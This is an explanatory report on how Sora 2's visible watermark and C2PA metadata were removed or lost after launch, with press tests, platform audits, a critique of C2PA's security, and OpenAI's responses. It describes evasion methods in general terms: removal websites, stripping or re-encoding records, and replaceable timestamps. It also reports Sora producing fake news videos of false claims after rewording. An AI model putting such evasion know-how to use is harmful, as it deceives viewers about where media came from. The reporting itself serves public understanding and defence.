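# Watermark removal after the launch of OpenAI's Sora 2, October 2025

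## What happened to Sora 2's watermark in the first weeks?

Sora 2 is an AI model that makes short videos with sound from a written description. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025 with a social media app, also called Sora, and withdrew the product on 26 April 2026. OpenAI put a moving logo on downloaded videos to help people recognise them as AI-made. Within a week of the release, websites that erased the logo were easy to find, and a clip without the logo had collected millions of likes on TikTok.

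### The app and its safeguards

In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI presented the model as a clear advance on earlier video generators, with dialogue and sound effects that matched the picture and motion that followed the laws of physics more closely. The app had an endless vertical feed like TikTok's, but the model generated every clip. Users typed a description and received a video of about ten seconds. They could also record their face and voice once and then appear in their own clips or, if they allowed it, in other people's. OpenAI opened the app first to iPhone users in the United States and Canada, free but by invitation only. It still passed a million downloads in less than five days, according to Bill Peebles, OpenAI's head of Sora (Engadget, *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*).

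Everyone using the Sora app knew that the clips were artificial, but people made them largely to share, and viewers on other platforms lacked that context. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI announced three safeguards: a visible watermark, C2PA metadata and internal search tools.

A visible watermark is a logo drawn into the picture. Sora's was a small cloud with cartoon eyes, and on downloaded videos it moved around the frame, as NPR noted in *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025), an early look at the app. The movement made the logo harder to crop out than one fixed in a corner, because cropping it out would also remove a large part of the picture.

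C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, is a signed record of a file's origin and edits that travels with the file. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that sets the standard. Viewers see this information only if a platform or program reads the record and displays the result.

OpenAI's staff could use search tools to trace a clip back to Sora by its images or sound, "with high accuracy" in the company's words. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a similar reverse video search, built for the first version of Sora and used by OpenAI's intelligence and investigation team. These tools could help OpenAI answer a question about a particular clip, but they didn't help people who saw it while scrolling.

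Some AI companies also use an invisible watermark, a pattern spread through the picture or sound that software can read but people do not notice. Because it is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that leaves the metadata behind. OpenAI's launch page does not make clear whether Sora clips carried one. The company mentioned "visible and invisible provenance signals" there, meaning marks or records of where a video came from, but named only the logo and the C2PA metadata.

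Readers interpreted "invisible" in different ways. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo told NBC News about an "invisible watermark" that only OpenAI could test, according to the university's *OpenAI's Sora 2 thrills and alarms the internet* (2025). The New York Times used the same term for what seems to have been the metadata, in a December report that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). OpenAI's later review of its own methods, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), mentions only visible watermarks and Content Credentials for Sora. "Invisible" therefore more likely meant metadata, though the omission does not rule out a separate invisible watermark.

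The logo had exceptions from the first day. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that all outputs carried it, but in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document of the same date, it promised the logo only on videos downloaded from the app or its website. That left out clips that developers would later make through the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Field (2025), in *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*, quoted OpenAI's release as saying that for some web downloads by subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month plan, "watermarks may be omitted except when real people are depicted". In 2024, OpenAI had similarly let paying users of the first Sora download files without the logo because artists had found that it got in the way of their work.

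The metadata may also have been missing from some files. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, a user reported finding it only on Pro downloads that had no logo. If this one person's test holds generally, erasing the logo from an ordinary download left a file with no public mark.

### How the tools spread

When Sora 2 launched, experts told The New York Times that people could edit out its moving logo "with some effort", according to a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Until recently, videos were reasonably reliable as evidence of actual events*. A week later, people only had to upload a file to have the logo removed.

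On Monday 6 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged to reporters that people were already finding ways to remove the watermark. The next day the technology news site 404 Media published *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. 404 Media had found about half a dozen websites that removed the watermark, all easy to find through an ordinary search on social media. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable.

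On 8 October, Field (2025) also reported for The Verge, in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, that removers and video tutorials were multiplying. Some people used ready-made tools and others wrote their own code. Axios reported on 12 October, in *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*, that removal tutorials had appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the release. By then, boasting about having found a way to remove the watermark had become a meme.

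Around 11 October, a small technology blog reported that, besides watermark removers, people had released tools that added a Sora logo to ordinary footage, which could make a genuine video look AI-made (Roboin Blog, *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos*, 2025). So within two weeks of the launch, neither the presence nor the absence of the logo reliably showed whether a video was AI-made.

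These are publication dates, so the tools must be somewhat older. Farid said that removal services appear within hours of a new model's release, but he was talking about AI models in general. None of these reports dates the first Sora remover or counts users. They do show that anyone who wanted to remove the logo in the second week of October could find a way without technical skill. Removal services remained available after that. In December, a New York Times report in The Star described several companies that had sprung up to offer them.

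### How well removal worked

The tools repaint the area under the logo. Reported results range from flawless to visibly smudged, and most reports are based on very few trials.

404 Media tried three of the websites, and each removed the logo "seamlessly" in seconds. In mid-October, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), analysts at the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, ran a Sora video through one free tool. It took about four minutes and left small irregularities, such as blurring where the logo had been. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, they judged that an unsuspecting viewer could still take the video for authentic footage.

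Jeremy Carrasco, a video analyst who debunks AI clips on YouTube and TikTok, had looked at more examples than either outlet tested. He told Axios that some tools were "nearly perfect or imperceptible", especially if the video was very simple. For less successful removals, he advised people to look for a "spongy block" where the logo had been.

Carrasco's remark about simple videos helps reconcile the other two accounts. If the quality of the repair depends on the footage as well as the tool, three clean results and one blurred one are about what a handful of trials would produce. 404 Media did not describe the clips it used or how closely anyone examined them, so "seamless" is best read as how the results looked to someone watching normally. None of these testers ran the same set of clips through several tools, which a real comparison would require. The difference between seconds and four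 minutes matters less, because even the slower tool took no longer than Sora often needed to make the video.

Videos with poorly removed watermarks also circulated. One Sora video in a Russian disinformation campaign, about a corruption scandal among Ukraine's leaders, had its watermarks "crudely obscured", according to The Star. The Star also noted that people scrolling quickly on a phone can miss a logo that is still there. A faint blur is presumably easier to miss. Carrasco's advice works for someone who is already suspicious and willing to stop and look.

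### The clips that lost their logo, or never had one

On the weekend of 4 and 5 October, a video went viral on TikTok in which a woman on the subway proposes marriage to the stranger next to her, and he accepts. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, pointed it out to 404 Media. One copy, which had no watermark, had almost 5 million likes. Tobac said many commenters who were usually hard to fool had believed it.

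Weatherbed described another early case for The Verge, in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*. The clip had what appeared to be a blurred-out Sora logo. It imitates security-camera footage of a man catching a baby that has apparently fallen from an apartment window. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, had identified it as AI-generated. It had almost two million views on TikTok and no visible label from the platform, and thousands of commenters were questioning whether it was real.

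That smudge makes the baby video better evidence of tampering than the subway video, whose clean picture could have explanations other than a removal tool. The subway clip could have come from a Pro account, the API, or another company's model. More Pro clips seem to have become available without the watermark during these weeks. Around 11 October, users reported that text-to-video clips from Pro accounts no longer had the logo, and that it had disappeared from their older clips too. Clips made from an uploaded image kept it, as did everything from the cheaper Plus plan. Roboin Blog, which collected the reports, found no announcement from OpenAI.

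The subway video almost certainly did not come from OpenAI's API, because the clip was already popular when the API preview opened on Monday 6 October. The exception for Pro subscribers, which had applied since the launch, would explain the missing logo as well as a removal tool would, and 404 Media did not establish which it was. The clip's popularity therefore shows how far an unmarked AI video could spread, but it is weak evidence of how many people were using the removal sites.

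Firmer evidence comes from the end of October, when the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact looked into an Instagram video of elderly people in punning Halloween costumes, which had 1.9 million likes by 30 October. The clips came from a TikTok account for the "Basin Creek retirement village". No such place exists, but the account linked to a shop that sold branded shirts for $29.99 and told buyers their money would help keep the village running. PolitiFact found the same videos under the same username on Sora, which settles where they came from, and concluded that the creator had removed the watermark before uploading them to TikTok. It did not say how the creator had removed it.

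### What an unmarked clip could carry

In October, NewsGuard tested mainly whether Sora would turn known falsehoods into convincing video, which is more harmful than a fake marriage proposal on a train. Trying to remove the watermark was only a small part of the test.

On 14 October, two analysts took 20 false claims from NewsGuard's database that had spread online between 24 September and 10 October. They typed each one into Sora as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor presenting the false claim as fact.

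Rubinson and Chomnalez reported that the results included videos of a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots, US immigration officers detaining a toddler, and a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing the brand's sponsorship of the Super Bowl. Five of the 20 claims had originated in Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five. At least one video, of the toddler, looked more realistic and was more persuasive than the blurry, cropped image that had originally circulated with the claim.

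The analysts could not tell why Sora had refused these four requests and allowed the rest. Two concerned medical claims, one about Tylenol and one about COVID-19 vaccines. The other two concerned National Guard troops pepper-spraying protesters and an alleged Israeli role in an attack on a British synagogue.

The 80 percent figure counts claims for which Sora complied within three tries; on the first try alone, the rate was 55 percent. The analysts left out six recent claims that centred on named public officials, because Sora's rules blocked videos of public figures, so the rate for all the false claims then in circulation might well have been lower. The sample of 20 claims was also small, and the test measured what Sora would produce, not how many people would believe it.

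Sora typically made a video in under five minutes, and the free tool took about four more to erase the logo. A person with no editing skills could therefore turn a one-sentence false claim into a news report without a watermark in roughly ten minutes. The analysts described removing the logo from only one of the 16 videos, but nothing in their account suggests that a clip's subject affected how well the tool worked.

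NewsGuard also found clips that had spread with the watermark intact. Three Sora videos that seemed to show police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters in early October drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. The watermark was visible, though viewers had to know what it meant, and many users appeared to believe the videos anyway. It is therefore hard to say how much protection viewers lost when people removed the watermark from other videos.

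## Why did the hidden metadata not make up for a missing logo?

Platforms seldom used the C2PA metadata in a video file to identify Sora clips without a logo, although in principle they could. People could easily delete the metadata, the big platforms discarded it on upload, and some Sora videos may never have carried any.

### How C2PA metadata works

C2PA metadata starts as a list of statements about a file, such as which program made it and whether AI generated it. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification current when Sora 2 launched, calls these statements "assertions".

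The program that makes the file then ties the list to that file with a cryptographic hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the data. It adds the hash to the list and signs the result with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. The program usually stores the signed list inside the file.

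A signature shows that the signer holds a particular key, but not who the signer is. A certificate links the key to a named company or product. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking the applicant, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to verify websites, as C2PA (2025) noted in a paper answering its critics.

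To check a video, a viewer's software or a platform recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on the list. If everything matches, the software can show who signed the file and confirm that the content has not changed since. If any check fails, the software should not show the record's contents, according to C2PA's security guidance.

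For a Sora clip, a successful metadata check means that OpenAI declared the video AI-made and that the file has not changed since OpenAI signed it. The check does not establish that the statements in the metadata are true.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

This design exposes tampering because editing the video breaks its match with the hash, and rewriting the record breaks the signature. But deleting the whole record leaves an ordinary video file with nothing to compare. C2PA acknowledges that its system "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of a record.

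Most videos never had a metadata record, because adding one is optional and many cameras and programs don't do it. A missing record therefore cannot distinguish a stripped Sora clip from genuine phone footage. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe", and it advises against judging a file on that basis alone.

In October 2025, Rachel Tobac, the security executive who pointed out the viral subway proposal, told 404 Media that she had seen tools defeat AI metadata by altering a video's hue and brightness. A colour change alone leaves the C2PA record in the file, but the video no longer matches the record's hash, so the check fails and warns anyone who runs it. But the tool also has to save the recoloured video as a new file, and a tool that does not support C2PA may leave the record out, in which case there is no warning.

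Either way, viewers no longer get a valid statement that the video came from OpenAI. Tobac was right about the result, but the colours matter less than her remark suggests, because any edit to the picture breaks the match and someone can delete the record without changing the picture at all. The makers of such tools may have been trying to defeat invisible watermarks or detectors, which do depend on the picture, but 404 Media did not report how the tools worked.

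### What happened when people uploaded a clip

Posting a clip was enough to remove its metadata, so no special tool was needed. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), reporters generated a video with Sora and confirmed that it had C2PA metadata, which identified the clip as AI-made and named OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted the clip to eight social platforms using the default settings.

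All eight platforms stripped the metadata, so nobody who found the clip there could use it to check the clip's origin. Only YouTube disclosed anything, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers had to open. It did not mention AI. Since the reporters had kept the default settings, YouTube presumably recognised the clip from the file itself, then published a copy without the metadata.

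Platforms can strip metadata without meaning to hide anything. They routinely make smaller or more compressed copies of an upload, and the old record would no longer match the changed data. C2PA describes this as a common way for social media platforms to remove or corrupt records. A platform could sign a new record for its copy that notes the change, but none of the eight platforms gave users access to one.

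The test used only one clip, and other settings or file types might have given a different result. But the outcome was the same on all eight platforms, which fits C2PA's own description of what platforms do. It is also hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with the standard. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of these platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee, and in 2024 TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, said users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry had to keep improving its methods.

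In the week of Sora 2's launch, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a smaller test that came even closer to the case of a missing logo. It made a Sora video of a fake fire at the United Nations, cropped out the logo and briefly uploaded the result to Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. None of the platforms labelled it. Indicator did not report checking the metadata, and cropping would have invalidated or removed it, so the platforms may have had no usable record. They would have faced the same problem with an ordinary user trying to pass off a Sora clip as real.

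### Did every Sora video carry the metadata?

OpenAI stated on its launch page of 30 September 2025 that all Sora videos had C2PA metadata. It repeated the claim on 23 March 2026 in *Creating with Sora safely*, but by then it claimed the visible watermark only for "many outputs". Outside tests gave mixed results.

The Washington Post found the metadata on its clip in October 2025, but reported that Sora's API added neither the logo nor the metadata. The article does not describe how the reporters established this, and OpenAI did not respond to their questions. The finding contradicts OpenAI's statement about "all Sora videos" if that phrase included videos made through the API. OpenAI may have meant only videos from the app and website, but it did not say so.

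The LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* raises a different problem, because it reports finding metadata only on Pro downloads without the logo and none on ordinary downloads. The tester saved the clips from Sora's website and checked them with C2PA's official software. The post is undated but probably comes from about 11 October or later, because that is when users began reporting Pro downloads without the logo. The exact date these downloads became available is uncertain. OpenAI's launch page stated that all outputs carried the logo at launch, while the release quoted in The Verge allowed exceptions for Pro users. In October, The Washington Post reported that, according to company documentation, Pro users could download some videos without the logo.

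A third possibility is that the metadata may have been lost because of how the video was saved. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports, from what it calls a quick test, that Sora's own download button kept the metadata, while another way of saving the same video from the web page lost it. A screenshot shows a record that OpenAI issued on 24 January, evidently in 2026, about three months after the Washington Post's test.

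These results may not conflict. The Washington Post did not report whether its clip had a logo or which plan the reporters used. If they had a Pro download without the logo, their result agrees with the one on LessWrong. The LessWrong tester may have saved some clips in a way that lost the metadata, as The Decoder's writer did on purpose. OpenAI may also have changed its system between October and January. Weatherbed wrote in The Verge that every Sora clip had the metadata, but described no test that would settle the matter.

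A proper comparison would have taken clips from each plan, saved them in each available way on the same day, and checked every file for both the logo and the metadata. None of the testers did this, and because OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, nobody can repeat the tests on new downloads from the app. People who kept their original files could still check them.

Suppose that in mid-October 2025 someone made the same short street scene from a text prompt in the free app, on the Pro plan and through the API. No tester followed one clip through all these stages, so the table combines the separate tests to show which marks each copy would probably have had.

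| Source of the clip | At download | After logo removal | After upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free app | Logo present. Metadata disputed: the LessWrong test found none on clips with a logo | No logo. Any remaining metadata would fail the check, because the picture has changed; nobody tested this | Metadata gone, judging by The Washington Post's clip. The logo stays unless someone has removed it |
| Pro plan | No logo, according to users quoted by Roboin Blog. Metadata present in the LessWrong test | No logo to remove | Metadata gone, judging by The Washington Post's clip |
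| API | No logo, according to Roboin Blog and The Washington Post. No metadata, according to The Washington Post | No logo to remove | No marks to lose |

Once someone removed the logo from the free clip and posted all three clips, viewers would have found no public mark on any of them. The dispute about OpenAI's claim therefore matters most for the period before upload, when a journalist or platform might still have had the original file. It also matters for judging whether OpenAI kept its promise.

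### Whether platforms became better at labelling

A platform can read a video's metadata and use it to label the video, even if it then strips the metadata from the copy it publishes. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally. He expected more of them to show it to users in the coming months.

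Two audits by Indicator allow a rough check of that forecast. For the first, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the generator in its app.

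For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 AI-generated images, or 14 percent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The two audits used different sets of files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

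The overall percentages understate how well some platforms handled OpenAI's files. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, analysed the March results and found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. Many of the other failures occurred because companies used incompatible types or versions of metadata. Meta marked its AI images with an older type that LinkedIn did not read, while Instagram read that type but apparently not C2PA. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA but followed different versions of the specification, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's version.

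By March 2026, a month before Sora closed, an unaltered OpenAI video had a good chance of being labelled on three large platforms, an improvement on the Washington Post's result. But Indicator tested AI content that still had its marks, so its results don't show that these platforms could recognise a Sora clip after someone had removed the logo. Indicator also found that whether a video got a label could depend on the device used to upload it.

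### Can people trust a record that survives?

If more platforms display C2PA metadata, more people will rely on it, and errors in the records will do more damage. In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, argued that C2PA's specifications do not meet their own security goals. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advised against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their full technical study covered version 2.2 of the specification, which was current when Sora 2 launched, along with checking software and C2PA's certification programme. They also used formal methods, which search mathematically for attacks that a set of rules permits.

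They criticized C2PA for combining sound parts badly and did not dispute the underlying cryptography. Their clearest example concerns revoked certificates. Adam Horshack had used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed users that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy.

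An AI image with a camera maker's signature comes with apparent proof that it is a photograph, whereas a stripped Sora clip looks like any other unmarked video. For someone who only wants to hide a video's origin, deleting the record is simpler than exploiting any of these flaws.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that people could replace the trusted timestamp, meant to show when a file was signed, without the checking software detecting the change. The hash does not cover every part of a file, and the team changed the recorded location on a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature. Records can also start to fail the check as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

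C2PA and Adobe do not appear to have answered the study publicly. C2PA had already defended its approach to several of these issues in a September 2025 paper responding to earlier critics. The paper recommended that programs store evidence of a certificate's status in the record, but this does not meet the objection because the check remains optional. It also explained that a trusted timestamp keeps a record valid after the certificate expires. The researchers later managed to replace the timestamps on which this defense depends.

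C2PA pointed to its certification programme's security requirements for products that create records. Golaszewski and colleagues objected that the programme sets no such requirements for products that check records, and that C2PA relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

Checking a file can also expose the person who does it. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026) highlighted the team's finding that public checking websites receive the full file, the user's internet address and the time of the check. McCollum, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bristol, was concerned that this information could endanger people such as journalists in conflict zones.

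According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, includes some of the changes they suggested, as does Google's Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

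## How did OpenAI respond?

Five days after releasing Sora 2, OpenAI promised a more visible logo. A day later, Altman acknowledged that people were already removing the existing one. When later asked about removal, the company's spokespeople either listed its safeguards or did not reply. OpenAI closed Sora in 2026, a decision that news reports attributed mainly to its cost. It then added stronger marks to its images and audio but not to video.

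### The first week

On Sunday 5 October 2025, Bill Peebles announced "cameo and safety improvements" in a post on X. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* quotes the opening of the post. People could now give written instructions about how others used their likeness in cameos, the feature that let users appear in clips. Peebles also said the team was working on ways to make the watermark on downloaded videos "clearer and more visible", as Field reported for The Verge.

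A clearer logo helps viewers who would overlook a small one. It may be no harder to remove, because removal tools repaint whatever the logo covers. A larger logo would, however, require them to fill in more of the picture.

Altman spoke to reporters the next day at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. "I also know people are already finding ways to remove it," he said of the watermark. A reporter asked how the company would apply safeguards in the API, where it had not promised a logo. According to Field, Altman did not specifically answer.

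Altman gave a general argument for releasing Sora when OpenAI did. He said other companies would soon have video models as good as Sora, and their videos would have "none of our safeguards, and that's fine, that's the way the world works". He argued that OpenAI should use the time before then to show the public that almost indistinguishable fake video now exists, because people pay much more attention to a technology when they can use it than when OpenAI describes it. Altman called this "co-evolution" of technology and society and said he knew of nothing else that worked. He repeated the argument that month on a podcast run by the investment firm a16z.

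Hany Farid, the Berkeley image expert, agreed with part of this. He had told 404 Media that it was only a matter of time before someone released a model without such safeguards. But when WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* played him the podcast clip, he said it was "a really odd argument" that OpenAI may as well do this first and make money because somebody will do it anyway. He said that people were misusing Sora in foreseeable ways and that OpenAI was adding guardrails only after seeing the damage.

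Even a perfect Sora logo would have marked only one company's videos, so Altman's prediction about rivals does point to a real limit. But it is a weaker defence of a logo that people could easily remove. The public could learn from Sora how convincing AI video had become only if viewers found out that they were watching AI video, and those who believed the unmarked subway proposal video did not.

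A reporter also asked whether OpenAI's approach amounted to "move fast and break things". "Not at all," Altman replied. He said that users mostly complained about too many restrictions, and that OpenAI was starting conservatively and would "find ways to allow more over time".

### Answers to reporters and campaigners

OpenAI did not respond when 404 Media asked for comment for its 7 October article on the removal sites. Ten days later, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix replied to Rubinson and Chomnalez, the NewsGuard analysts who had erased a logo with a free tool. Felix listed the three safeguards OpenAI had announced at launch and said the company took action when it detected misuse. He did not address their question about how easily people could remove the watermark.

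On 10 November 2025, J.B. Branch, technology advocate at the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote to Altman calling on OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 from the apps, the website and the API (*Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model*, 2025). Most of the letter concerned harms other than watermark removal, including deepfakes of people who had not consented, fetish videos of real women, and political disinformation. Under the heading "Total Failure of Technical Protections", Branch wrote that free tools could erase the watermark in under four minutes, which "renders the provenance controls useless".

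That conclusion is too strong because erasing the logo did not disable OpenAI's internal search tools. The letter cites 404 Media for the four-minute figure, but it is closer to NewsGuard's result.

In its letter, Public Citizen asked OpenAI to promptly confirm the withdrawal of Sora 2, and it sent copies to congressional oversight committees and the Federal Trade Commission. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Ortutay and O'Brien (*OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, 2025), and no later public answer to the letter is known. Sora stayed available. The week before the letter, OpenAI had extended it to Android phones in the United States, Canada and several Asian countries.

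OpenAI did reply to the Business & Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations about their conduct. On 4 December the Centre sent OpenAI the complaint that people were using Sora to make dehumanising videos of immigration raids, and that it was "incredibly easy" to hide the watermark. In its answer of 12 December, quoted in the Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns* (2025), OpenAI said that many different tools produce AI videos, so dealing with deceptive ones "requires an ecosystem-wide effort". It described its own part as a "layered approach" and listed the same three safeguards as Felix, but the quoted passage does not mention watermark removal.

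In December OpenAI also declined an interview with WBUR and sent a statement that repeated its reply to the Centre almost word for word. The company promised to keep strengthening the safeguards but did not describe any particular change.

OpenAI was more direct about whether ChatGPT could identify AI-generated content. After a later test by NewsGuard, Felix acknowledged that it could not. A person who doubted a Sora clip without a watermark therefore could not rely on ChatGPT to check it.

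### Changes to the logo and the rules

OpenAI wrote on its launch page, "At launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark," which did not commit it to watermarking all outputs later. In its December statements, it still described watermarks "on downloaded videos" without mentioning any exception. On 23 March 2026, it wrote in *Creating with Sora safely* that "many outputs" carried moving watermarks "which include the name of the creator". The new wording is consistent with the logo-free Pro downloads that Roboin Blog had reported in October 2025.

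The March page introduced videos made from photographs of real people, such as family and friends, once the user had confirmed that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI kept a firm promise that these videos would "always have watermarks upon sharing". The promise did not cover clips made from text alone, such as the invented news broadcasts in NewsGuard's test.

It is unclear when OpenAI added the creator's name to the watermark. The March page is the earliest known OpenAI text to mention it, but the company's October and December statements describe the watermark only briefly, so the name may have appeared well before March. OpenAI did not say whether the version with the name was the clearer watermark that Peebles had promised. The name could lead viewers to the account behind a clip, but anyone who erased the logo would presumably erase the name too.

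OpenAI could also have acted against the people involved. Farid had asked in October whether it would ban users who got around its safeguards. In the Sora 2 System Card, OpenAI said it would remove content or penalise users who broke its rules, and that it would notify those users and let them respond. The rules listed there prohibited misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud, but did not mention removing a watermark.

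No known public record shows OpenAI suing or threatening the maker of a removal tool, or penalising a user for erasing the logo. A lawsuit would have been public, but OpenAI could have suspended accounts privately, so the lack of records is weaker evidence that it did not penalise users. The company's statements about taking action give no examples or numbers.

OpenAI responded faster to other complaints about Sora. Within days of the launch it gave copyright holders more control over their characters. On 16 October it announced an agreement with Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, and on 20 October another with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. Branch told Ortutay and O'Brien that this was "all well and good if you're famous". OpenAI never explained the difference in speed, but it may be partly because viewers deceived by unmarked videos had no comparable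 organisation to negotiate for them.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, one day after publishing the revised safety page. "What you made with Sora mattered, and we know this news is disappointing," it told users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API, and its developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, confirms that the company shut the API down that day without a direct replacement.

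The reported reasons for discontinuing Sora concern money and computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. A spokesperson said the research team would turn to simulating the physical world, to help robots with practical tasks.

*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. Daily users peaked at around a million shortly after the app's launch and soon fell to less than half that. Before announcing the closure, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products. Sora's team had proposed training another video model for ChatGPT, but the company decided against the expense. The closure effectively ended a partnership in which Disney was to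 license its characters to OpenAI and invest up to $1 billion.

None of these accounts gives watermark removal as a reason for the closure. The Associated Press mentioned the complaints about deepfakes in its report, but did not say they caused it. OpenAI may return to video, since The Information has published an article headlined *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

The closure could make old clips harder to trace. OpenAI told users that it would permanently delete their Sora data after any final period for exporting videos. It did not say whether its internal search tools depended on that data or would remain in use.

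### New marks for images, audio and text

On 19 May 2026, about three weeks after the app closed, OpenAI announced a broader programme for marking AI-generated content. It consisted of C2PA conformance, an invisible watermark for images, and a public checking tool.

Conformance means that C2PA now recognises OpenAI's software as meeting its requirements for creating records. OpenAI had already been adding these records, called Content Credentials, to its images since 2024 and later to Sora's videos. The company said the new status would give platforms a trusted way to read, preserve and pass on the records.

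OpenAI began adding Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID, to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. The company argued that metadata and watermarks compensate for each other's weaknesses, because metadata can hold more detail, while a watermark may survive when the metadata is lost. The Washington Post's upload test had shown the need for this seven months earlier. OpenAI did not mention that test or the removal tools, so the page does not establish that Sora's problems prompted the programme.

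The third part let the public upload an image and check it for both marks. On 31 July, OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio, extended the checker to audio files and let other companies build the checks into their own software. On 5 October, it announced it was expanding the work to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, only approved organisations, such as research institutions, can check text.

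None of these announcements extended the new measures to video. The API could still generate Sora clips for four months after the programme began, but OpenAI did not announce SynthID for their visuals or specify whether the "supported audio" included their soundtracks. OpenAI says its public checker supports images, audio files and PDFs.

For an image, the developer version of the checker returns separate results for the metadata and the watermark. The metadata result is "detected" only if the image has a valid C2PA record that names OpenAI as the issuer and states that AI generated the image. A screenshot of a picture made with ChatGPT has no C2PA record, so its metadata result is "not_detected", but its watermark result may still be "detected" if the SynthID pattern has survived.

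If the checker finds neither mark, the result does not establish where the image came from. OpenAI says one of its own images could produce this result if someone stripped the metadata or damaged the watermark, or if the image came from an older model or from before OpenAI used these marks. Another company's AI could also have made the image. OpenAI therefore tells developers not to treat the result as proof that a person made the content, and to have people review important decisions. It also limits how many checks an organisation can run and forbids repeated queries meant to help someone remove or evade a watermark.

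These tools are little help with the Sora clips still in circulation. Of OpenAI's tools, only the internal ones are known to be able to trace a clip that has lost both its logo and its metadata, and the company may no longer run them.

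## Can marks of origin work when people want to remove them?

Marks of origin work on the many clips whose makers leave them in place, but are unreliable on the few whose makers want to deceive. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove than a logo, though skilled people can still remove them. Laws in California, the EU and China now require AI companies to mark their output, but only the Chinese rules ban removal tools.

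### What the critics wanted

Rachel Tobac and Hany Farid, the best-known critics of Sora's watermark, both told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to stop using watermarks. Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum". She thought C2PA metadata would still work on "less persistent" makers of AI clips, but not on "dedicated bad actors", so she wanted social media companies to label AI videos on upload and hire large teams to limit the spread of scams.

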